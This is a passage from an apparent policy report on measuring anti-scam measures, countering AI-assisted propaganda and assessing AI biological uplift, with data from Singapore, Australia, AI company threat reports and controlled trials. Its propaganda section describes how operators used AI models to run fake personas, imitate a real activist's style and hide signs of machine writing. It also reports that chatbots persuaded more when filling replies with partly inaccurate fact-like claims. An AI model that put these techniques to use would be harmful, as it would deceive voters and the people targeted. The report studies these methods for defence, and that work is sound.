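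The FBI's estimate of prevented losses, in the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026), is a more relevant measure. If the warnings prevented all of those losses, each one saved about $63,000 on average. That is plausible for investment fraud, where victims often pay repeatedly, but the estimate depends on a guess about how much more each person would have sent. The total is only about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025, which was up roughly a quarter from the year before.

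The crackdown covers all scams, whether or not they involve AI. Investment frauds in which victims mentioned AI caused losses of $632 million, about 3% of the 2025 total. The real share involving AI is probably higher, since that figure covers only investment fraud.

### Anti-scam centres in Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre is a police unit that works directly with banks. In May and June 2026, the centre and five banks used automation to find customers at risk faster. They sent more than 3,800 text alerts to over 3,300 people, Fintech News Singapore reports. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) puts the losses averted at over S$38 million.

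That averages roughly S$60,000 per foiled attempt, while the average reported scam in the first half of 2026 cost about S$24,400. The operation may have concentrated on unusually large payments. The police may also have counted money that the victims would never have sent.

The Singapore Police Force reports that it "recovered" S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026. According to a footnote in its brief, this is money it froze in scammers' and helpers' accounts, not money it returned to victims. An agency comparing national results would need to count frozen and returned money separately.

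Singapore has also tried a method much like contact tracing in an outbreak. The police gave selected banks the account numbers and holders' details for accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. Counting scam-related phone lines by supplier can help too. Of the 47,500 such lines that the police disrupted, 11,032 belonged to a single brand, eight Telecom. Judging the brand's risk would also require knowing how many customers it has.

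Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, part of the consumer regulator, combines reports from five organisations and refers suspicious material to companies. In 2025 it referred more than 8,400 websites for assessment, which led to the removal of over 7,500 scam addresses, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, goes further by giving companies legal duties to prevent and respond to scams. When the 2025 loss figures came out, Consumer Action's *Wrong direction* criticised the framework as still "gathering dust". It began on 1 July 2026, according to Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* (2026).

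| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, reported cases | 51,501 | 37,308 | 16,821 |
| Singapore, reported losses | about S$1.1 billion | S$913.1 million | S$410.6 million |
| Australia, reported losses | A$2.0 billion | A$2.18 billion | A$554.1 million (two sources only) |

Australia's annual figures combine five sources, but its half-year figure combines only two, so the last column doesn't mean that losses have halved. None of these totals separates AI-enabled scams from the rest, so they wouldn't reveal a rise in AI-enabled scams if a country's scams fell overall.

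### Whether the measures reduced losses

Reported scam cases in Singapore fell by 27.6% in 2025, and losses fell by 17.9%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). The police credit their measures for much of the improvement.

The latest fall is less certain. Chua (2026), in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, reports that losses for that half-year were again 17.9% lower than a year before, but that the police had meanwhile raised the figure for the first half of 2025 from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million by reclassifying cases. Compared with the original 2025 figure, the fall is 10%. If the police eventually revise the 2026 figure upwards by the same proportion, it will become about S$450 million, which is also 10% below the revised 2025 figure.

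Subtracting the revised first-half figure from the 2025 total leaves about S$413 million for the second half. Unless later revisions change that total, losses have been nearly flat since the middle of 2025. The improvement may have come from something that happened by then, and measures introduced in 2026 have yet to show a clear effect on total losses. Some of these measures, including the government's new login method against phishing on 1 July and stricter codes for online platforms in August, came too late to affect these figures.

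The timing also makes it hard to credit Australia's framework with the fall in losses. Losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, before Parliament had passed the framework, and rose in 2025, while it was not in operation. Companies may have improved their defences because they expected new duties, but in that case comparing losses before and after the law's start date would miss that effect.

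A change in method can make scam losses appear to fall sharply. In New Zealand, the online safety charity Netsafe and its partner estimated losses at NZ$3 billion one year and NZ$503.5 million the next, though the share of adults who had encountered a scam barely changed, from 82% to 83%. The partner had changed how it calculated losses, and the new estimate rests on 90 survey answers, according to News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026). If a minister had launched an anti-scam campaign between the two surveys, the five-sixths drop could have been mistaken for its effect.

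### Movement to other channels

Scammers blocked by a new obstacle can try another route, and Singapore's figures allow a rough test of how often they do. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, scams that began with a phone call fell by about half, from 3,206 to 1,631. E-commerce scams rose by 625, impersonation of friends or colleagues on social media by 190, and fraud through fake or hijacked business email by 106.

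Cases in the shrinking categories fell by at least 3,700 in total. Even if scammers who had switched methods were behind every additional case in the growing categories, those cases would have offset only about a quarter of that fall. Displacement within Singapore therefore seems to have been partial, at least by number of cases.

The result looks worse when measured by money lost. Losses to business email fraud nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million, although there were only 262 cases and a few very large ones could account for much of the increase. The test also doesn't measure displacement to other countries. If scammers in Cambodia find Singapore difficult, they can call people in another country instead, and this will appear as a success in Singapore's statistics.

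In Australia, text-message scam contacts fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, while losses to scams that began online rose by 21%. Blocking texts may have pushed scammers onto social media and websites, but online scams may have been growing anyway. The register of approved sender names for texts began only on 15 December 2025, so it cannot explain a fall over the whole year.

Losses also became less concentrated in a few types of scam. The five types that cost Australians most, led by investment fraud, made up 71% of losses in 2024 and 60% in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. Losses to those five fell by about A$130 million, while losses to other types rose by nearly A$300 million. Offenders may have moved into less familiar schemes, or the organisations that supply the data may have classified more cases as "other".

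An agency can limit the problem by deciding in advance which outcome to measure. If it blocks texts, it should measure losses across all channels, because text scams could fall without reducing the amount people lose overall.

### Warnings, delays and liability

It is hard to judge any single measure from loss statistics, because governments and banks introduce several at once. Levi found little research on reducing online fraud against the public, and the figures that banks publish are mostly year-on-year comparisons.

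Bankwest, an Australian bank, reported that its customers' scam losses fell by 43% in the year to June 2026. A new check that alerts customers when a recipient's account details look wrong is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because banks across Australia had adopted it and national reported losses still rose by 1% in the first half of 2026. Bankwest may have done something else well, or a few large losses may have inflated the previous year's total.

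Warnings may not stop a payment even when they raise doubt. *Scam alert* (Martin, 2026) reports Commonwealth Bank research in which 30% of scam victims had suspected fraud and gone ahead anyway. This suggests that doubt alone is often not enough, but the figure cannot show how often warnings fail, because it excludes people who became suspicious and stopped. If 1,000 people had doubts and 900 of them stopped, the remaining 100 could still make up 30% of all victims.

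A bank could test a warning by randomly choosing which suspicious payments receive it, then comparing how much money each group later reports as lost, including money sent through other banks. The trial would need to be large because reported scams are rare. Singapore has run a public exercise in which automated callers imitate scammers, with about 5,000 participants. If they were split into two equal groups, each group would have about 15 cases a year at the 2025 rate of roughly six reported scams per 1,000 residents. Even if training prevented a third of the cases in one group, the difference between 15 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

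A payment delay gives the target time to talk to someone else and the bank time to investigate. If a delay applies only above a certain amount, an evaluator can compare payments just above that amount with those just below it, which should otherwise be similar. Scammers may learn to ask for several smaller payments, so the evaluator has to add up everything a customer sends over the following weeks.

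Liability rules can give companies a financial reason to prevent scams. Britain requires banks to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally between the sender's bank and the recipient's. The recipient's bank opened the account that the scammer used and is often best placed to notice the misuse, but without such a rule it may lose nothing when a scam succeeds. AI providers and social media companies pay no share, so the scheme does little to encourage defences that stop scams before victims try to send money.

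Reimbursement also changes the data, because victims have more reason to report when they may get their money back. Recorded cases could therefore rise after a successful reform. Some customers might also become less careful, although few people would risk months of deception for an uncertain refund. An evaluation should survey victims as well as use banks' records, and should report losses before and after reimbursement separately, so that a shift in losses from customers to banks is not mistaken for a reduction in fraud.

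### The cost to honest customers

Every defence at the payment stage also stops some honest payments, such as paying a builder or lending money to a daughter. In a hypothetical example, a bank handles 10 million transfers a month, of which 1,000 go to scammers. If it delays 60% of the scam payments and 0.5% of the honest ones, it holds up 600 scam payments and about 50,000 honest ones, or about 83 honest payments for each scam payment.

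If half of the victims whose payments are delayed decide not to pay, the bank prevents about S$7.3 million in losses, based on Singapore's average loss of about S$24,400. That is S$146 for every honest payment it delayed. Most customers would probably accept a short wait on those terms, but they would be much less willing to accept a refusal, or a frozen account when rent is due.

The average is also misleading because much of the money is lost in a few large cases. The median loss in Singapore was only S$1,350, and fewer than 5% of cases involved S$100,000 or more. Delaying large payments to new recipients would therefore protect much of the money at risk without affecting most everyday transfers. It would do little for the many people who lose smaller sums. For those buying coins on a fake dating app, removing the app would be a better defence.

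Stronger measures require better evidence about the person they restrict. Singapore limits access to new bank accounts and phone lines for people it has identified as helping scammers, and its police can restrict the bank account of a victim who refuses to believe a warning. The police publish an estimate of the losses they averted, but that figure leaves out the harm the measures cause. A bank or agency that uses such measures should also publish how many honest payments it delayed, for how long, and how many restrictions it later reversed.

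## Responding to AI-assisted propaganda

Anyone who acts against AI-assisted propaganda needs a definition that separates an influence operation from ordinary political speech, even when both carry the same message. This is because some mistakes cannot be reversed. A bank can release a wrongly delayed payment the next day, but a platform that wrongly silences a speaker in the last week of an election campaign cannot restore the lost time.

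### Who speaks, how they speak and what they say

Anthropic defines influence operations broadly, as efforts to manipulate public debate with the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence people, "typically" while hiding who is behind them. For counting cases, an agency could use a stricter definition. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public debate or an official decision that meets two conditions:

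- The organisers hide or falsify who is speaking or who is paying.
- Accounts, outlets or people that appear independent follow a common plan.

The agency counts everything one group of organisers runs as one operation, whether that involves ten fake accounts or a thousand. As with scams, it records AI's role separately.

Investigators often describe an operation by its actor, behaviour and content: who speaks, how they do it and what they say. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) follow roughly this order. The definition above uses only the actor and the behaviour, because content is a poor test. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign probably run by a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The operators posed as Americans and complained that AI data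 centres were raising household electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. Many real Americans have the same complaint, so a platform that removed posts for their message would have silenced them too.

Some operators have no fixed message. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that took whichever side its customers paid for. The agency used Claude to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. The sites' behaviour exposed the network. They all ran on shared infrastructure, and on 11 September 2025 several published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

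The stricter definition leaves out some propaganda. For example, an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts. Viewers who know they are watching Russian state television are not deceived about who is speaking, so this would not count as a case. A related operation in Moldova would count, because a former editor of the Russian outlet Sputnik fed stories through a chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets so that each claim seemed to have independent confirmation.

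### Grading an operation by how far it spreads

Operations differ greatly in reach, so a count of them should be paired with a severity scale. *The Breakout Scale* (Ben Nimmo, Brookings Institution, 2020) sorts operations into six categories using evidence that outsiders can check. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use the scale. In the table, "Fish Food" is an OpenAI case and the other examples are Anthropic's.

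| Category | How far the operation spreads | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 posts praising Kenya's energy minister |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | LKM's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", a content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Russian-directed radio in the Central African Republic |
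| Five | Celebrities or political candidates amplify it | – |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | – |

LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It also had about 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others to comment on the articles. Yet most of the content Anthropic found drew little visible response from real people, and nothing suggested that it had spread beyond the network's own accounts.

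The radio operation produced less material but spread it further. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to prepare pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast it daily on FM. Local news outlets and Telegram channels repeated it. The operator also had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to "Russia and its contingent", and scored the staff's articles to decide whom to dismiss. Anthropic put the operation in Category Four, though it does not say how many people listened.

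Distribution seems to have mattered more than the text in "Fish Food" as well. A user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six X accounts published one each. The most successful post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 from an account with 827. Total views differed more than 2,600-fold, but views per follower differed only about fourfold. Six posts are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the operator's problem was finding an audience and that better writing would have helped little.

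A category describes the route a message takes, and it may not reflect how many people saw it. OpenAI placed "No Bell", a probably Russian operation, at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had published its articles under the name of a scholar who does not seem to exist. The operation's largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. "Fish Food" stayed in Category Three, although one of its posts had 150,000 views.

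*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale is also better suited to operations that aim to go viral than to those that target a few people privately. In one case from Anthropic's report, operators aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. They also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included arrest histories. Anthropic graded this Category Two, yet the danger to one of those contacts could be far greater than to a million people who scroll past a fake news story. An agency should record the worst harm to an individual alongside the category.

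Low grades are also hard to interpret because Anthropic closed several of the operations before they could build an audience, and some would have been graded higher if left alone. The most skilful operators may never appear in any report.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

The cases show how often operations fail to reach people. Experiments with chatbots can show what happens once a person is paying attention.

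The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models and then rated the statement again. The models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

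A typical treatment conversation took nine minutes and moved opinion by about 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Personal data about the participant added less than half a point. An instruction to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, or at least with claims that looked like facts, raised the effect by 27% compared with a plain request to be persuasive, more than any other instruction the team tried. A version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% under others. Training aimed at persuasion could add even more. When the team trained a second model to choose the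 most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, the effect of a small open-weight model rose from about 6 points to 9, about the same as one version of GPT-4o. An operator could run such a model on a private computer, where no provider would see it.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support shifted by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the change lasted a month. The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer people had firm views about it.

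Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) later measured actions as well as opinions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation with a chatbot raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, but with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the experiments could have missed a moderate link. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. A covert campaign might therefore achieve more by getting existing supporters to act than by converting opponents, and an opinion poll could miss this effect entirely.

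None of these experiments tested a covert campaign. The researchers paid people to talk to an AI, whereas a propagandist has to get strangers to engage. The experiments don't show whether a persona posing as a neighbour persuades better than a chatbot that is openly an AI, or how persuasive a hundred such personas could be over a year by agreeing with each other. The participants also heard one side for a few minutes, without the opposing messages they would meet in a real campaign.

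A hypothetical example shows how much an operation's effect depends on its reach. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and an operation gets 1% of them to hold a conversation. If the conversations shift support by 2.5 points, a third of that shift lasts until election day, and each lasting point wins one vote per hundred people reached, the operation gains about 830 votes. That could decide a very close local race but hardly ever a national one. Field evidence on older methods is similar. A study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign in the United States found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

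### The warning about swarms

That campaign relied on people, who must be paid and can work only so many hours a day. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 22 researchers that *Science* published in 2026, warns that AI could remove those limits. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

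False consensus is a greater fear than clever argument. People often adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think. A swarm could place personas in many separate communities, have them arrive at the same view in different words, and make a fringe position look popular. Older detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, for instance by posting the same text at the same time. A swarm would avoid mistakes like LKM's three-minute burst.

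Fully autonomous propaganda swarms are still mostly a forecast. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence in October that such swarms were running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. The Iranian exile operation fits that description. Its AI agents shared long-term memory files and could keep producing content without someone directing each session, but a committee still approved the work.

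In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring. Platforms would scan live traffic for statistically unlikely coordination, and outside auditors would check how well they did it. Because nobody can inspect an attacker's swarm, researchers would release simulated swarms into artificial social networks and see which ones the detectors missed. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies, would set common standards of evidence and publish verified incident reports. They also want to cut the profits, for example by paying nothing for views from fake accounts.

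An observatory would formalise the information sharing that already happens through personal contacts. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan accounts, one from Meta led OpenAI to "No Bell", and the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the radio station. AI companies see an operation while its staff are writing the posts, and platforms see it once the posts appear, so neither can grade it alone.

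Constant scanning is harder to get right because real protest movements also produce sudden waves of similar posts, and fake accounts are rare enough in most conversations that even a good detector would flag many genuine accounts. A high score could justify a closer look at an account, but it would be weak grounds for closing it.

### From removing accounts to blocking sites

Responses differ in how far they interfere with what ordinary people say and read. Removing fake accounts interferes least, as long as they really are fake. It can also work quickly. In late 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused and the campaign apparently went ahead without it, but the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The most viewed of the campaign's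 YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views.

The same operators also tried to use account removal against their targets. They claimed to have provoked a Chinese dissident, Hui Bo, into angry replies on X and then filed thousands of complaints about those replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account but couldn't confirm why. A platform that acts automatically on the number of complaints can help propagandists silence the people they target.

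Public exposure tells people who is behind the posts without removing them. It helps most when it includes evidence others can use, such as the web addresses and account names Anthropic published for a sample of LKM's sites. But it can also spread a message that almost nobody had seen, and some operators may welcome the resulting distrust.

The interests of whoever exposes a propaganda campaign also matter. OpenAI depends on new data centres, and its June report linked criticism of them to China. The company said the operation exploited existing concerns and found little or no audience, which is why it graded the campaign Category One. But a developer could easily use such a report against residents who oppose a data centre for their own reasons. Independent researchers should be able to check the evidence before anyone relies on it.

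#### Warnings before people see the message

Prebunking teaches people to recognise manipulation before they meet it, usually through a short video or game. Considerable evidence supports it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, concludes that such lessons make people less susceptible for at least a week, and for three months or more with reminders. In a trial on YouTube, prebunking also made users better at spotting manipulative techniques when researchers asked them to.

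In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed participants a 90-second video about emotional manipulation partway through a simulated feed. Across four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts in only one, where every post was either an invented example of emotional manipulation or its neutral counterpart. The effect disappeared when the feed contained real tweets or invented posts with other kinds of manipulation.

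A test on the real platform, X, was less informative. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) aimed video advertisements at 967,640 users and found no meaningful change in what they posted, but only about 7.5% could have seen a video. If a video had cut sharing of unreliable links by 10% among those who saw it, the cut across the whole group would have been less than 1%, which is very hard to distinguish from noise.

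*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates what would happen if everyone saw such a video, and predicts about 1.6 fewer retweets per user in a month. The prediction assumes the effect lasts all month, but earlier research cited by Roozenbeek and colleagues found that this video's effect faded within 48 hours.

Longer lessons may work better for those who finish them. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports better judgement without more cynicism in a July experiment with American adults. About 15% of those assigned to read about manipulation strategies dropped out, compared with 8% of the others. A public campaign would lose many more because its audience would not be paid to stay.

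Prebunking is cheap and silences nobody, so it is worth doing even for a small benefit. But it does little against an operation like the data-centre one, because a sober comment linking to a real article contains none of the tricks that the videos teach viewers to spot.

#### Labels and blocking

Labels that identify text as AI-generated seem to do little to weaken its argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites an experiment in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. Propagandists also won't label their own text, and several in the 2026 reports removed dashes and other signs of machine writing. A label that names a hidden sponsor is more useful to readers, but it requires an investigation, and if the investigators are wrong, the platform will have publicly accused a real person of being fake.

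In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues suggest "AI shields" that would let each user choose whether to hide or mark posts that probably come from a swarm. However, swarms could file false reports to get their opponents' posts marked and their own cleared.

Blocking prevents people from reading something even if they want to. The European Union banned broadcasts by RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and Moldova blocked Sputnik's local site the same year. Anthropic later found text generated by Claude on a Telegram channel called "Sputnik Moldova 2.0", where one post had about 2,000 views. Moldova's block had not stopped the outlet, although its audience may have shrunk.

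Courts can sometimes act against propaganda on narrower grounds than its content. In September 2024, the US Justice Department used trademark and money-laundering law to seize 32 web addresses from a Russian operation that had imitated the sites of real newspapers. Those grounds would not have applied to a genuine newspaper with the same opinions. Orders to remove political posts directly, such as Brazil's, give officials far more discretion.

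### When a government should speak during an election

A government warning about a propaganda operation can itself change votes. Ministers who decide when to issue warnings can use them against their rivals. But if nobody is allowed to make that decision, voters may not learn of an operation until after the votes are counted.

Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, first used in 2019, sets out how to warn the public about threats to an election. During the campaign, the intelligence agencies, the police and the foreign ministry brief a panel of five senior civil servants. The panel decides whether one incident, or several together, threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. It considers how far the incident could affect voters, whether it could damage the election's credibility and how reliable the intelligence is. If the members agree that there is such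 a threat, they inform the prime minister, the other main party leaders and the election agency. They then tell the public what happened and how people can protect themselves, and the prime minister cannot veto the announcement.

The panel made no announcement in 2019 or 2021. A public inquiry later concluded that foreign interference had not changed which party won either election, but might have affected the result in a few constituencies. With a single high threshold, officials have no good way to tell the public about an operation of that size. In the 2025 campaign, the agencies therefore held regular press briefings about smaller incidents. In April they described an operation on the Chinese app WeChat concerning Mark Carney, then prime minister, and said it did not threaten the election as a whole. A severity scale lets officials report an operation and also say that it is minor.

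France gives this work to VIGINUM, a permanent agency set up in 2021 within the secretariat for defence and national security. VIGINUM looks for operations that meet four criteria: a foreign actor is involved; the spread is deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated; the claims are plainly false or misleading; and they could harm the nation's fundamental interests. It works from publicly accessible data and has no power to remove posts. During elections it passes its findings to the authorities that supervise campaigns and broadcasting, and at other times it often publishes them with technical evidence.

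In February 2024, for example, VIGINUM exposed a network of at least 193 pro-Russian websites, now usually called the Pravda network. Few people read the sites. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that their main audience is software that collects text for training AI models, so this is another case in which having few human readers doesn't rule out harm.

Canada's test requires officials to predict the effect on an election, while most of the French criteria cover conduct that officials can document. However, the French criterion about false claims could exclude an operation that spreads accurate stories through fake personas, and the requirement for a foreign actor excludes domestic operations such as the one in Kenya. Neither country's body can order a new vote, as Romania's constitutional court did in 2024 when it annulled a presidential election.

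The United States has closed most of its equivalents. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress did not renew it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that replaced it in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. That month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also put its election disinformation staff on leave. In August, the director of national intelligence announced that the Foreign Malign Influence Center would close and other offices would take over some of its work. Much of what Americans learn about covert operations now comes from companies, which choose what to publish.

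### Whether the disease comparison invites censorship

Rubio justified his decision by accusing the office of having silenced Americans. Critics of the public-health approach have a related worry that treating a false opinion as an infection makes the people who hold it seem like carriers, and isolating them seem like a health measure. Governments used the language of an "infodemic" to justify restrictions on the press during the COVID-19 pandemic.

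The usual reply is that rules can target deception about identity without restricting opinions. Schroeder and colleagues defend their detectors this way, because a system that checks provenance and coordination doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. This is a good reply in the clearest cases. Closing LKM's accounts didn't stop anyone from taking either side over Rwanda, and the owner of an advertising agency has no obvious right to pose as 70 local newsrooms.

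The rule against deceiving readers about identity works less well for people who hide theirs for good reasons. A dissident who writes under a false name, or runs a second account in case the first is shut, breaks it. Verification that lets people post anonymously after proving they are human would help, but millions of people have no identity papers, and a dissident would have to trust whoever checks them. A narrower rule could forbid only one operator pretending to be many people. This would protect a lone anonymous writer but not a group of activists who share accounts for safety.

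The rule also misses deception that uses real people. The radio station in Bangui employed real staff. In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Listeners could see who was speaking but not who had written the testimony. Requiring people to disclose who pays and directs them would cover some of these cases, but governments have used "foreign agent" laws, which have a similar purpose, to harass charities and journalists.

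Even when a rule ignores content, officials must choose which accounts to investigate. They may look hardest at networks that annoy them, find violations there and leave their allies' networks alone. Each removal would be correct, but enforcement as a whole would be politically biased. Publishing every case with its evidence, and letting independent researchers test the same detector on all parties, would make this bias easier to notice.

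Officials may also struggle to tell who is fighting propaganda and who is spreading it. A platform that Anthropic linked to a Turkish technology company ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister. The platform presented itself as a tool against disinformation, and its operators tried, apparently without success, to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator.

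## Judging how much AI adds to biological risk

Agencies can learn about scams and influence operations from past cases, but there is no public record of a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Why a count of zero is weak evidence

If attacks happened independently and at a steady rate, a period without any would rule out, at 95% confidence, rates above about three divided by the number of years observed. Three years without an attack would therefore rule out only rates above about one a year. Showing that attacks happen less than once in a thousand years would take about 3,000 years without one. The rate is also unlikely to be steady, because each new model could change it, so a lack of attacks in 2025 is little help in judging a model released in November 2026.

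Researchers and companies therefore look for evidence that can appear before an attack. Capability tests measure what a model can do by itself, such as answering expert questions about viruses. Trials measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than with other available resources. Companies also search their records for signs of concerning use. Each kind of evidence helps to estimate part of a simple product:

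added chance of an attack per year ≈ people who try each year × rise in each one's chance of success

Tests and trials help estimate how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. AI companies' records give only a rough idea of how many people attempt an attack, because most people who ask about dangerous organisms are not planning one.

### Small probabilities and very large harms

People usually weigh a rare harm by multiplying its probability by its size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would kill a million people, that safeguards on AI models remove half of the risk that AI adds, and that these safeguards cause 20 deaths a year by slowing medical research.

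| Chance of an attack that AI adds each year | Expected deaths a year | Deaths the safeguards prevent | Deaths the safeguards cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 20 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to justify the safeguards, though most people would ignore a risk that size in their own lives. If the risk were 1 in a million, the same safeguards would cause 40 times as many deaths as they prevented. Nobody knows which estimate is closest to the truth, and informed people could reasonably disagree by a factor of a thousand.

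The size of the harm is also a guess. If an attack would kill 10 million people, the break-even chance falls from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 250,000. Someone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify any restriction this way, so the argument needs independent evidence that the probability isn't negligible. There is at least evidence that capable actors exist, since Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. But those states already employ experts, so AI may help them less than it would help a beginner.

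The table also doesn't show that a pandemic can't be undone, unlike a restriction, which a company can lift within a month. That is a good reason to be stricter than the averages alone would justify while better evidence comes in, as long as someone collects that evidence and is willing to relax the restriction.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the eight-week trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

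Participants worked alone on five tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The team set goals but didn't tell participants which methods or materials to use. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

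AI users did better on smaller measures. Their success rate was higher in four of the five tasks, and 69% of them kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of AI lowering the chance of success.

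So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed well over 600 participants for an 80% chance.

The transcripts and surveys suggest why AI didn't help more. The models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and beginners would have struggled to spot the errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

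AI helped novices far more with work on a computer than with work in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work, and may depend on how much the user already knows. Trained scientists have the manual skills that the novices were held back by lacking, so a null result for novices can't be applied to experts.

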